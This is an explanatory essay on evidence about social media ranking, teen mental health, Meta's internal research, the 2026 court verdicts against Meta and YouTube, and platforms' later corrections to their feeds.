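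Some evidence suggests that the effects differ between people. Haidt and Rausch describe a trial, *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025), with 220 people aged 17 to 25 who were already distressed. Those who limited themselves to an hour of social media a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious and slept better than the others. Because the trial included only distressed people, it can't show that they benefited more than people who weren't distressed would have. The preprint found that cutting back reduced anxiety more in studies whose participants had started with heavier use.

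In a 2022 study, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues found that social media use seemed to matter more at certain ages, 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Haidt and Rausch use these findings to argue for a higher minimum age, although Orben and Przybylski are sceptical of the broader claims of harm.

The 2022 PISA data also suggest a mixture of good and bad effects. Teenagers who spent seven or more hours a day on social media were more likely than light users to give their lives the top score, but also more likely to give them a very low one. The pattern was clearest among boys. Non-users were similarly divided, so the heaviest users may include both very sociable teenagers and very lonely ones.

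### Why expert reviews disagree

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the evidence in 2023. It decided that published research "did not support the conclusion" that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level (*Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health*, 2023). The committee thought that social media could both harm and help, and that the result differed from person to person. It also noted that most studies couldn't establish whether social media use affected health or the reverse.

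The report found that the evidence was insufficient, not that the platforms were safe, and much of the evidence above is newer than the report. Haidt and Rausch complain that Mark Zuckerberg cited the report to the US Senate as if it cleared his company.

Sceptics and critics both appeal to expert opinion. Haidt and Rausch have publicized a 2025 consensus exercise. They say most of the experts in it shared concerns about the effects of smartphones and social media on adolescents. Experts can share these concerns and still doubt that anyone has proved causation, and the result of such an exercise depends on which experts agree to take part.

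Reviewers may also disagree because they read different research. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar types of study, but less than 1 per cent of their sources overlapped. They also differed in how accurately they cited their sources and how far they acknowledged their limits. Przybylski is a participant in the debate, but readers can check the overlap themselves. The small overlap is a good reason not to settle the question by counting the reports on each side.

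### Facebook before the feed

One of the strongest studies of social media and mental health, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), used Facebook's gradual rollout to American colleges. Facebook opened to a few colleges at a time from 2004, before admitting the general public in 2006 (American Economic Association, *Social media and depression*). The study compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that hadn't.

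This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a score for poor mental health rose by five points at colleges with Facebook and by three at colleges without it. The researchers would attribute the extra two points to Facebook. The comparison removes anything that affected all students, such as a recession, and any lasting difference between colleges. It could still mislead if colleges received Facebook just as something else was making their students unhappy.

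Students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, and more of them said that poor mental health had affected their academic work. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports increases of 9 per cent for depression and 12 per cent for generalized anxiety disorder. If these are relative increases, and 20 in every 100 students had been depressed beforehand, Facebook would have added about two more. Braghieri and colleagues think students' mental health probably worsened because they compared themselves unfavourably with others.

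Haidt and Rausch include the study in their case, and it is good evidence that social media can harm young people. But the dates make it very hard to blame engagement ranking. News Feed didn't launch until September 2006, when the rollout to colleges was largely over. At first it only listed updates by time, so even students surveyed soon after the launch didn't have an engagement-ranked feed. The harm must have come from something else about Facebook, perhaps social comparison, which is possible with just profiles, photographs and classmates.

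Studies of broadband have a similar limitation. Haidt and Rausch cite research from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that found mental health worsened after fast internet arrived in an area, especially among young people and women. In Italy, for instance, hospitals diagnosed more mental disorders, and in the United States suicide rates rose. They also found one study with the opposite result, on American broadband from 2000 to 2008, whose researchers attributed it mainly to better local economies. Fast internet brings games, pornography and messaging as well as social media, and it brings ranked and unranked services at the same time. These studies therefore add to the evidence that something online harms some young people, but they can't be used to tell which part of it does.

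Some of the gravest harms also have little to do with the order of posts. Haidt and Rausch discuss sextortion at length, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate images. It usually takes place in private messages, and a chronological feed wouldn't prevent it.

### What ranking adds

Ranking plausibly makes social comparison worse, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. If a flattering photograph gets more likes than an ordinary one, a system that predicts likes will show it to more people. A girl who pauses to look at thin models may be shown more of them. Ranking can also show her posts from strangers, whose bodies and holidays are likely to be more enviable than those of her classmates.

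Helliwell and colleagues report that in Latin America, using platforms designed mainly for communication was clearly associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms with algorithmically chosen content tended to be associated with lower happiness. In the Middle East and North Africa, the most problematic platforms were used passively and showed mostly images, often from influencers.

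This would be expected if ranking were harmful, but the two types of service differ in many other ways. WhatsApp has hardly any influencers, and people with plenty of friends have more reason to use it. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health* makes a similar point about a study that followed individual teenagers. On days when they felt closer to their friends, they spent more time talking to them on Snapchat or WhatsApp, but the closeness could easily have come first. Likewise, spending hours on TikTok could cause a bad day or result from one.

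Audits can show more directly what a ranking system does. A researcher opens two accounts registered to 13-year-olds, then lingers on dieting videos with one and skips them with the other. If the first account then receives many more dieting videos, the ranking system must have responded to the lingering. Haidt and Rausch say that the platforms' algorithms feed self-harm content to millions of vulnerable teenagers every week. An audit could test whether accounts that behave like those teenagers receive such content but, like the audits of YouTube, couldn't establish how many real people see it or whether it makes them worse.

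Other evidence makes the concern reasonable. According to Government Technology, the National Academies' committee found that algorithms designed to maximize engagement can direct young users' attention to harmful content. However, the National Academies' *To minimize harms and maximize benefits of social media to adolescent health* says that much remains to be learned about specific features of the platforms. In one internal Instagram survey, 37 per cent of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26 per cent of all users. In their audit, Kaplan and colleagues found that an unwanted topic often came back once accounts stopped marking its videos "Not Interested". A teenager recovering from an eating disorder might therefore have to keep rejecting the same kind of video for as long as she used the app.

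A gentler feed may not improve mental health. The five alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and when Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues hid toxic posts, symptoms of anxiety and depression increased. Neither experiment was about adolescents or removed the kind of material that worries parents most. But unlike the reduction trials, both changed what people saw in their feeds and then measured how they felt.

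A direct test would give some teenagers a ranked feed and others a chronological one, let both groups use the app as much as they liked, and follow them for a school year. Ideally, it would assign feeds to whole classes, so that friends had the same kind, and measure harm both on average and among those already struggling. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. Outside researchers have usually changed feeds with browser extensions, which don't work inside phone apps, so a trial with teenagers would probably need social media companies' help.

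## Did anyone choose these effects?

People explain the harmful effects of feeds in three main ways. Some say that nobody planned them. In their account, product teams kept whatever changes raised their metrics, rivals did the same, and publishers and political parties adapted to the ranking. Others say that the companies learned of the harm and carried on because stopping it would have slowed their growth. American school districts, states and families have made roughly this case in court. The companies say that they kept improving their products and that people chose to use them. When lawyers questioned Zuckerberg in Los Angeles in 2026, he asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

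All three explanations could be partly true. A feed could suit most of its users, harm some of them by accident, and go on harming them after the company found out. Drift becomes choice when decision-makers know of a harm, have a workable remedy and reject it to protect their target.

### What Meta's researchers found

The best-known evidence of what Facebook knew about these effects comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied before she left the company in 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing them that September. On a 2019 slide about Instagram, researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

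Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image. It added that on 11 of the survey's 12 issues, struggling girls said Instagram made things better rather than worse. The survey also relied on girls' own judgments of what caused their feelings, and such judgments are often unreliable. The slide is therefore weak evidence that Instagram caused the harm, but good evidence that some of the company's staff believed it did.

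Project Mercury may have been more informative because it was an experiment. In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked selected users to deactivate their accounts for a week. Those who did reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025). That article describes a study of Facebook and Instagram, but a later version of the same report in Carrier Management (2025) mentions only Facebook.

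The study became public in November 2025 through a filing by lawyers for school districts suing Meta and other companies. The lawyers say that Meta stopped further work and said internally that media coverage of the company had tainted the results. Staff privately assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. One employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. Meta spokesman Andy Stone says the company stopped the study because its methodology was flawed.

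Stone's explanation is plausible, since people who quit a platform may feel better partly because they expect to. But this was a reason to run a better study, and Meta supported similar research by outside academics in the same year. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the deactivation experiments before the 2020 election, staying away for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

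The published experiments count against the accusation that Meta hid all evidence of this kind, because it helped outsiders produce some. They also suggest the average effect was small, although a small average effect can still mean many extra cases among millions of users.

Neither project is much evidence about ranking, since both took people off the whole platform. Allcott and colleagues also found in an exploratory analysis that the improvement among Facebook users came mainly from people over 35, and among Instagram users from women under 25. The average effect on Facebook users is therefore a poor guide to Facebook's effect on teenagers.

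The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. If Project Mercury did not measure teenage girls separately, that statement could have been literally true. Congress still would not have learned from it that Meta had run a relevant experiment and got an unwelcome result.

### Remedies that would have cost growth

The allegations about remedies are more serious than those about research. In *Meta shut down an internal study*, Jacobs reports the school districts' lawyers' claims that Meta designed safety tools for young people in ways that meant they were rarely used, and often blocked tests of more restrictive features because they might reduce user growth. The lawyers also say that Meta's ranking spread material related to eating disorders and body dysmorphia among teenagers, and that its leaders gave low priority to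 safety engineers' attempts to reduce this. Meta says the lawyers have taken the documents out of context and that its safety measures are broadly effective.

If the allegations are true, ordinary A/B testing could explain what happened without anyone deciding against teenagers' safety. Suppose a company refuses to launch any change that cuts daily visits by more than 0.1 per cent (an invented threshold). A tool that hides dieting videos from girls who linger on them will probably make some of those girls visit less, so it may fail the test, and so may the next such tool. This is drift if the people who set the threshold never thought about such cases. But if the company keeps the threshold after staff report that it is blocking protections, that is a decision.

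The clearest example concerns politics and misinformation rather than teenagers. Hagey and Horwitz reported that in April 2020 Facebook staff proposed reducing, for all content, the boost given to posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. An employee wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was a material trade-off with MSI, the 2018 engagement measure. If her note is accurate, he had heard about the problem and a proposed remedy, and gave priority to MSI. He may also have doubted that the remedy would work well enough to justify the trade-off.

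### Whether users chose the product

Zuckerberg's question has some merit. People return to these services every day, and experiments on how much they would have to be paid to quit suggest that many value them highly. But 78 per cent of participants in the digital addiction experiment set limits on their own use, so people keep using products in ways they would rather not. Some students actively used platforms they wished didn't exist.

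A Meta memo that the plaintiff's lawyers showed the Los Angeles jury raises the same difficulty. KIOS reports that, according to the memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps. Retention figures can't show whether this was because Instagram was the better product, as Zuckerberg could argue, or because it was harder to stop using, as the plaintiff could argue.

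Choice is also a weaker defence when the user is 11, two years below Instagram's minimum age. Zuckerberg testified that the age rule is hard to enforce because "a meaningful number of people" lie, as quoted in CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. That explains how some children joined, but another exhibit contained the advice "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." The documents therefore suggest that people at Meta deliberately sought very young users, but not that anyone wanted those users to be unhappy.

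### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a jury decided the case of a 20-year-old Californian identified in court papers as KGM. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at either 9 (CBS News) or 11 (KIOS). She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she developed depression and body dysmorphia. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. The companies pointed to abuse at home and learning disabilities, and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. One former therapist testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood".

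After nine days of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users adequately. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta ($4.2 million) and 30 per cent to YouTube ($1.8 million). The jurors were not unanimous, but California doesn't require unanimity in civil cases.

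The failure to warn is stronger evidence of choice than the negligence finding. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a company can be negligent about a harm it never noticed, like Winner's driver who never checked the brakes. A negligence finding is therefore compatible with drift. The failure to warn is harder to attribute to drift because the jurors found that the companies knew their platforms could harm minors, and a warning would have cost little.

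To award punitive damages, the jury also had to find "malice, oppression or fraud". Under California law, a person can act with malice by consciously disregarding other people's safety, even without wishing to injure anyone. The jury therefore found that the harm to KGM was more than an oversight, but it did not have to find that anyone intended it.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial. She cited "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed KGM regardless of any content on the platform, as quoted in CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users'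 social media addiction* (2026). No appeal court appears to have ruled yet.

No second jury in the Los Angeles litigation has reached a verdict either. A plaintiff whose trial was due in August settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and then withdrew her claims against Meta without a settlement, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). Two more plaintiffs were due in court that autumn. Meta settled with one and, days later, with the other, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap settled with both during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

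### What the jury could decide about causation

Jurors in a civil case usually decide what is more likely than not. In KGM's case, they had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, which did not require it to be the only or main cause.

Research on groups of people can inform that judgment but can't settle it. Suppose that 20 in every 100 heavy users become depressed, compared with 10 in every 100 light users, and that heavy use causes the whole difference. Ten of the 20 would have become depressed anyway, so for any one of them the chance that heavy use made the difference is 50 per cent. If *R* is the heavy users' risk divided by the light users' risk, the general formula is:

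chance that use made the difference = (*R* − 1)/*R*

Among British girls, the heaviest social media users were 2.65 times as likely as the lightest to meet the criteria for depression. If the whole association were causal, which researchers dispute, heavier use would account for 62 per cent of the cases among the heaviest users. With a ratio of 1.2, it would account for 17 per cent. Neither figure includes people who would have been depressed anyway but whose depression became worse.

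The jurors knew far more about KGM than they could have learned from any survey, including what had happened to her at home. But they couldn't observe how she would have fared without Instagram and YouTube. Whether they were right about her also doesn't settle how the platforms affect teenagers on average or how many other people they harm. Her case was a test case linked to about 2,000 others, all brought by people or institutions that say the platforms harmed them or those in their care, so the plaintiffs are not a random sample of users.

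The verdict is even less informative about engagement ranking. The court repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. A ranking system works mainly by selecting content, so the instruction excluded most of what such a system does. Endless scrolling, notifications and beauty filters don't depend on engagement ranking, since a chronological feed could have them too.

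### The New Mexico judgments

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The jurors imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. Much of the case concerned adults who used the platforms to prey on children. The verdict was mainly about how Meta had described the safety of its services, so it is better evidence that Meta deceived people than it is about the causes of depression.

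Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three more weeks of testimony without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers public health or safety, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* quotes him comparing Meta to a factory whose pollution harms everyone's air. He wrote that the harm to children likewise burdens families, schools, hospitals and the police. Winner used pollution as an example of drift, and the judge's comparison suits Winner's argument because factory owners want to sell goods, not dirty the air, but are still responsible for letting it happen.

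The judge's orders apply for five years. They include a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, hidden like counts, and no push notifications overnight or during schooldays (KANW, *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*, 2026). Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day, so many teenagers would never reach the limit.

Biedscheid refused to order changes to the ranking algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. He thought such orders could violate the First Amendment, conflict with Section 230 and put Meta at a competitive disadvantage. Meta could therefore keep its algorithms, although it was liable for a nuisance that the state had blamed partly on their addictiveness. Meta said it would appeal, and the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected the appeal to take "months, if not years".

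In October, New Mexico won a much larger judgment against Meta, for $25 billion, in a separate case about users' data and the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. According to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026), the state had also alleged in that case that Meta tolerated hate speech when it benefited the business. Meta is challenging that judgment too.

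### The free-speech objection

Meta calls the Los Angeles plaintiff's argument an improper attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. A newspaper editor exercises free speech in choosing what goes on the front page, even if readers find the result upsetting or hard to put down, and a company that orders a feed does something similar. The distinction between design and content can also seem artificial, because infinite scroll would not have held KGM's attention if the posts had bored her. If juries can award damages because lawful material was too absorbing, companies may try to avoid lawsuits from some teenagers by removing posts that help others.

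This is a serious objection to holding companies liable for ranking, but a weaker one for overnight notifications or visible like counts, which have little to do with what anyone is allowed to say. Biedscheid made roughly the same distinction. Kuhl let a jury award damages in a case that included infinite scroll, while Biedscheid declined to order Meta to change it. Damages and orders are different remedies, so the rulings don't strictly conflict. But appeals courts may have to decide whether a jury can penalize a company for a feature that a judge could not order it to remove.

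The objection is also about who may correct a harm, and it doesn't answer whether anyone chose that harm. An editor can be within his rights even when he knowingly publishes something harmful.

### When drift became decision

Winner distinguished effects that nobody could have foreseen from those that people could have foreseen and limited. Much of what Facebook and YouTube did until about 2012 had effects of the first kind. The team that built News Feed could hardly have predicted how feeds would affect a 15-year-old with a smartphone, because the modern smartphone did not yet exist.

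The years from 2012 to 2017 look more like Winner's example of rising city noise. YouTube had already learned that clicks were a poor guide to what viewers wanted, Facebook was fighting clickbait, and academics such as Tufekci were publishing warnings. The companies could have investigated the wider effects much sooner than they did. By the end of 2017, Facebook could no longer claim ignorance, because it was itself discussing research that found passive use could make people feel worse.

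Between 2018 and 2020, Facebook's effects on politics probably shifted from drift to decision. The 2018 ranking change was partly meant to correct a problem, and it would be unfair to say Facebook chose its side effects from the start. But by April 2019 the company's researchers had reported political parties' complaints that the change rewarded attacks, and a year later Zuckerberg was weighing a remedy against its effect on the engagement measure.

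The evidence that Meta knew of harm to teenagers dates from 2019 and 2020, with the Instagram slide and Project Mercury. The evidence that Meta rejected workable remedies is weaker, because much of it comes from documents that opposing lawyers selected and Meta disputes. At least some of the harm had probably become a choice by about 2020. After the disclosures of September 2021, no large platform could reasonably claim to be unaware of the problem.

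These dates apply to Meta, whose internal documents became public in unusual numbers. TikTok and Snap settled before any Los Angeles jury heard evidence against them, so less is known about what their executives knew and when.

Even a company that knowingly rejected a remedy did not choose the combined effect of every company's feed. No executive decided how many hours a teenager would spend across five apps, or what tone a country's politics would take. Competition limited what any one company could achieve alone, but it doesn't excuse a company for rejecting a remedy that would have helped its own users.

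## How much did the companies' own corrections reverse?

Since 2019, YouTube, Facebook and X have all voluntarily changed their ranking to reduce material that their engagement measures had favoured. To judge whether a change undid the harm, we need to know what the company altered, what anyone measured afterwards, how much of the problem remained and whether the change lasted. Most of the encouraging figures come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have been able to check only some of them.

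### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of the 9/11 attacks. The change applied to less than 1 per cent of the site's material and affected only recommendations, so people could still search for the videos or subscribe to the channels that made them. Outside evaluators gave up to nine opinions on each video they reviewed, and YouTube used these opinions to train software to find similar videos.

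YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* claims that by the autumn of 2019, Americans were spending 70 per cent less time on such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. The Washington Post pointed out that the company didn't release the underlying figures, such as how much time people still spent watching the videos. The 70 per cent also leaves out viewing that began with a subscription, a search or a link from another site. If unsubscribed recommendations had supplied 40 of every 100 hours spent on these videos (an invented figure) and other viewing hadn't changed, total time spent on them would have fallen by only 28 per cent.

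Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked the claim independently in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. From October 2018 to February 2020 they collected the videos that YouTube recommended after the latest upload from each of about 1,100 news and information channels, and used software to estimate how likely each was to promote a conspiracy theory. The share of recommendations that went to conspiracy videos fell from almost 10 per cent at its peak to 3 per cent in June 2019, which broadly supports YouTube's account. But when the researchers gave more weight to recommendations that followed popular videos, the share soon began to climb again. By early 2020 it was only 40 per cent lower than when YouTube announced the policy.

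Both figures could be correct, since one measures watch time and the other counts recommendations. Both may also overstate the policy's effect, because the comparison starts from around the peak of a boom in conspiracy videos at the end of 2018, and some of the fall might have happened anyway.

Part of the rebound came from different channels. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20 per cent of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5 per cent. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5 per cent to 25 per cent. Most of the rising channels mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones. Faddoul and colleagues suggest three possible explanations but couldn't tell which was right. Creators may have learned to get round the policy, YouTube may have automated work its staff had done by hand, or it may have relaxed its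 criteria because engagement fell or users complained.

*YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found that people also shared the demoted conspiracy videos less on Twitter and Reddit after the policy change. On Reddit, however, they shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels in general, so some of the interest probably moved to milder videos by the same creators.

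YouTube's change was therefore a real correction, though smaller than the headline figure suggests. Faddoul and colleagues found no coronavirus conspiracy videos among the recommendations, although many existed on the site, so YouTube could evidently suppress a topic when it wanted to. Because they used accounts with no viewing history, they couldn't test whether YouTube had changed its recommendations to people who already watched a lot of conspiracy videos.

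### Facebook's weights after 2018

Facebook eventually cut the weight on the "angry" reaction to zero. According to internal documents described by Nieman Lab, the company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook didn't change. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this finding, but it is more credible than a press release because the data scientists were reporting to colleagues rather than the public.

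Setting the reaction weight to zero is the clearest case of a correction that worked without a downside. It was also narrow, because comments and reshares still earned points. In the worked scoring example, the quarrel about parking still ranked above the holiday photograph after the change.

From late 2019, Facebook also removed some predictions from its value model. Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, explains that the company phased out models that promoted a post because the viewer would probably reshare it and other people would then engage with it. This applied only to posts about politics or social issues, though Hagey and Horwitz reported a similar change for health information. The change was still in force in October 2021, but Rosen gives no figure for its effect. When staff proposed in 2020 to extend it to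 all content, Zuckerberg reportedly wouldn't accept a material loss of engagement.

Other evidence also suggests limiting reshares works. The journalist Jeff Horwitz told the Harvard Gazette (2021) that, in Facebook research, slowing the fastest-spreading posts to the speed of the 85th percentile produced a "double digit" reduction in known misinformation. Iyer (2025) recounts in *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* that Facebook used a version of this approach in Ethiopia, where it reduced the spread of posts that had passed through a chain of two or more people. Such limits don't require anyone to decide whether a post is true.

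Facebook introduced a ranking signal to promote better news reporting and later removed it because it "did not have a significant effect on the news ecosystem", according to Meta's *Prioritizing Original News Reporting on Facebook* (2020).

### The emergency measures of 2020

Facebook went much further for a few weeks around the 2020 American election. It had prepared what it called "break the glass" measures, and made 63 emergency changes to the feed. The public knows the details of only twelve, from a leaked memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol.

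The best-known change used an internal score called "news ecosystem quality", or NEQ, which rated the quality of a publisher's journalism. According to Gizmodo Australia, the score normally had little influence on the feed, but Zuckerberg agreed a few days after the election to increase its weight. Traffic to mainstream publishers such as CNN and NPR rose, according to a New York Times story carried by Deccan Herald. In December Facebook reversed the increase, which a spokesman quoted by Engadget called "a temporary change".

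Another measure demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they broke the rules. A post rated 70 per cent likely to be hate speech lost 70 per cent of its distribution. Jackson, who helped write the leaked memo, says that internal messages suggest this was highly effective. But to catch most of the offending posts, Facebook had to act even when the estimated probability was low, so it must also have demoted many posts that broke no rules.

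Independent evidence on the measures is limited and mixed. Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent, but the election itself may explain part of the fall. Media Matters, a progressive advocacy group, tracked 1,773 political pages and found that the change to news ranking did little to reduce engagement with right-leaning ones. But engagement can stay high even when fewer people see a page, if its most committed followers respond more.

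Facebook ended several of the twelve known measures by early December, and reinstated some of them after the attack on 6 January. Rosen says the company turned measures off gradually, as warning signs, such as user reports, returned to normal, and kept many in force until the inauguration. His account is compatible with Jackson's dates, since Jackson describes only twelve of the 63 measures. Rosen also argues that the people who carried out the attack and those who incited them are responsible for it. He is right that there is no evidence the measures would have prevented it.

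A few changes became permanent. Facebook continued to demote videos from low-quality publishers, and it still appears to exclude groups less than 21 days old from recommendations. It dropped other limits on groups after an internal study found that the limits reduced harm but greatly slowed group growth.

### Turning politics down and up again

Meta's largest correction began in February 2021, when it started testing ways to show people less politics. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the tests in *Political Content in Feeds*, a post that Meta updated for the next four years. By August 2021 Meta was giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and more to the chance that a user would respond negatively. It applied the change worldwide in July 2022. In April 2023 it said it was moving further from engagement and towards survey answers about what people found informative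 or worth their time.

The change was more drastic than these updates suggest. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that Facebook had removed all weight on comments and shares for civic posts. In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board had also chosen the harshest option available, demoting posts on sensitive topics as much as possible.

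Internal research found several unwanted results. Views of publishers that Facebook considered high-quality fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell. People used Facebook less, and about 60 per cent of American users still thought it was bad for politics, the same share as before. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* reports that Zuckerberg ended the harshest demotion by the end of June 2022 because of its drawbacks. The company kept the change to comments and shares.

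One internal presentation included a likely reason for the disappointment. Meta had reduced civic content, but most users wanted at least as much of it as they already had and complained mainly about the divisiveness and misinformation within it.

Politics fell by more than half as a share of feed views, from 6 per cent around the 2020 election to less than 3 per cent, according to documents summarized by Social Media Today. Outsiders can't check those figures, but they have measured what happened to publishers and politicians.

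*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 5 million posts by 40 American news organizations. Reactions per post fell by 78 per cent from a peak around the 2020 election, and by about two-thirds compared with the two years before that peak. Even a two-thirds fall is far more than the company's 2018 change had caused. Meanwhile, reactions to pages such as Walmart's and the NFL's rose, so people hadn't just lost interest in Facebook.

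*A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) found that in Italy, re-elected members of parliament lost 72 per cent of their views per post. The fall began in September 2021, ten months before Meta announced the worldwide change. Accounts that Giglietto classes as extremist, many of them hostile to vaccines and the mainstream media, lost only 24 per cent of their views per post and made up for it by posting more. The table shows the average number of views each group's posts received per week.

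| Group | Before the policy | January 2023 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-elected members of parliament | 127.5 million | 25.1 million |
| Prominent politicians outside parliament | 167.3 million | 42.2 million |
| Extremist accounts | 43.4 million | 49.3 million |

A policy intended to calm the feed had left these accounts with a larger total audience than any group of mainstream politicians in the study. Giglietto's working paper covers one country, and Giglietto can't say whether the accounts posted more in response to the policy. In the United States, Talaga and colleagues found that low-quality outlets lost the most reactions, which seems to contradict both Giglietto's findings and Meta's internal research. The studies measured different things, and the internal research covered only part of the period, so it is unclear whether the policy improved the quality of what people saw.

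### The reversal of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would phase political content back in. Its *Our Approach to Political Content* now says that it treats politics more like other topics and may recommend political posts from accounts people don't follow. Around the same time, Meta switched off the ranking signals that had slowed the spread of likely hoaxes in the United States, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. Iyer, who used to work on these problems at Meta, wrote that it was unclear whether the company would also restore the rewards for comments and shares.

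The restored feed differed from the earlier one. Giglietto found that re-elected Italian politicians recovered to 65 per cent of their original views per post, but their posts got more reactions and comments than before the policy. Reactions rose from about 18 to 34 per thousand views. Meta may now be showing politics mainly to people who respond to it, which would fit the "more personalized approach" it promised. But the news in 2025 may also have been more provocative.

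In the United States, average reactions to news posts nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The data end five weeks after the announcement, and the rise may have begun in December, so the election and Trump's return to office could explain some of it. Publishers' websites benefited little at first. Media Operator's *Meta’s Content Policy Reversal Makes Almost No Difference for News Pubs* suggests that Meta may have brought politics back while still demoting links to other sites.

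The most visible correction since then has been X adjusting its weights to deal with angry replies, which its former head of product described in August 2026. Nobody seems to have measured the result independently yet.

### Controls left to users

Companies have also given users ways to correct their own feeds. A YouTube guide lists around ten controls, such as clearing watch history, removing unwanted videos and choosing topics. Other services offer chronological feeds, ways to reset recommendations and reminders to take a break. The companies publish very little about how many people use these tools.

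The evidence suggests that most people keep the default. In the X experiment, 24 per cent of participants were already using the chronological feed, but they were active users who had volunteered for a study, and X made the switch easy to find. TikTok's "Not Interested" option is hard to find. Most participants in the digital addiction experiment used time limits, but they had help setting them, and an ordinary reminder to take a break is much easier to dismiss.

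Meta's political content setting shows how much the default matters. In September 2024, Facebook users could change the default to see more political content, and by May 2025 they could change it to see less. Anyone who never opened the menu got whatever Meta's policy was at the time.

Instagram had a similar setting, which limited political posts from accounts that people didn't follow. In 2024, users discovered that an update had switched it on for them, and a Meta representative called this an error, according to The National (2025). The limit may have had a large effect. Fortune (2024) describes a study of five prominent accounts, including Hillary Clinton's, whose average reach per post fell by an estimated 65 per cent over ten weeks. Five accounts are too few to generalize from, but probably few of their followers had chosen to see less of them.

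### The main corrections compared

| Change | Company's figures or account | Independent measurement | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's borderline videos, 2019 | 70% less US watch time from unsubscribed recommendations | Faddoul and colleagues: conspiracy recommendations down 40%, weighted by views | Partly, up to early 2020 |
| Facebook's "angry" weight set to zero | Less misinformation, no loss of activity (internal documents) | None found | No known reversal |
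| Reshare predictions removed for political posts, from late 2019 | No figure for the effect | None found | At least until October 2021 |
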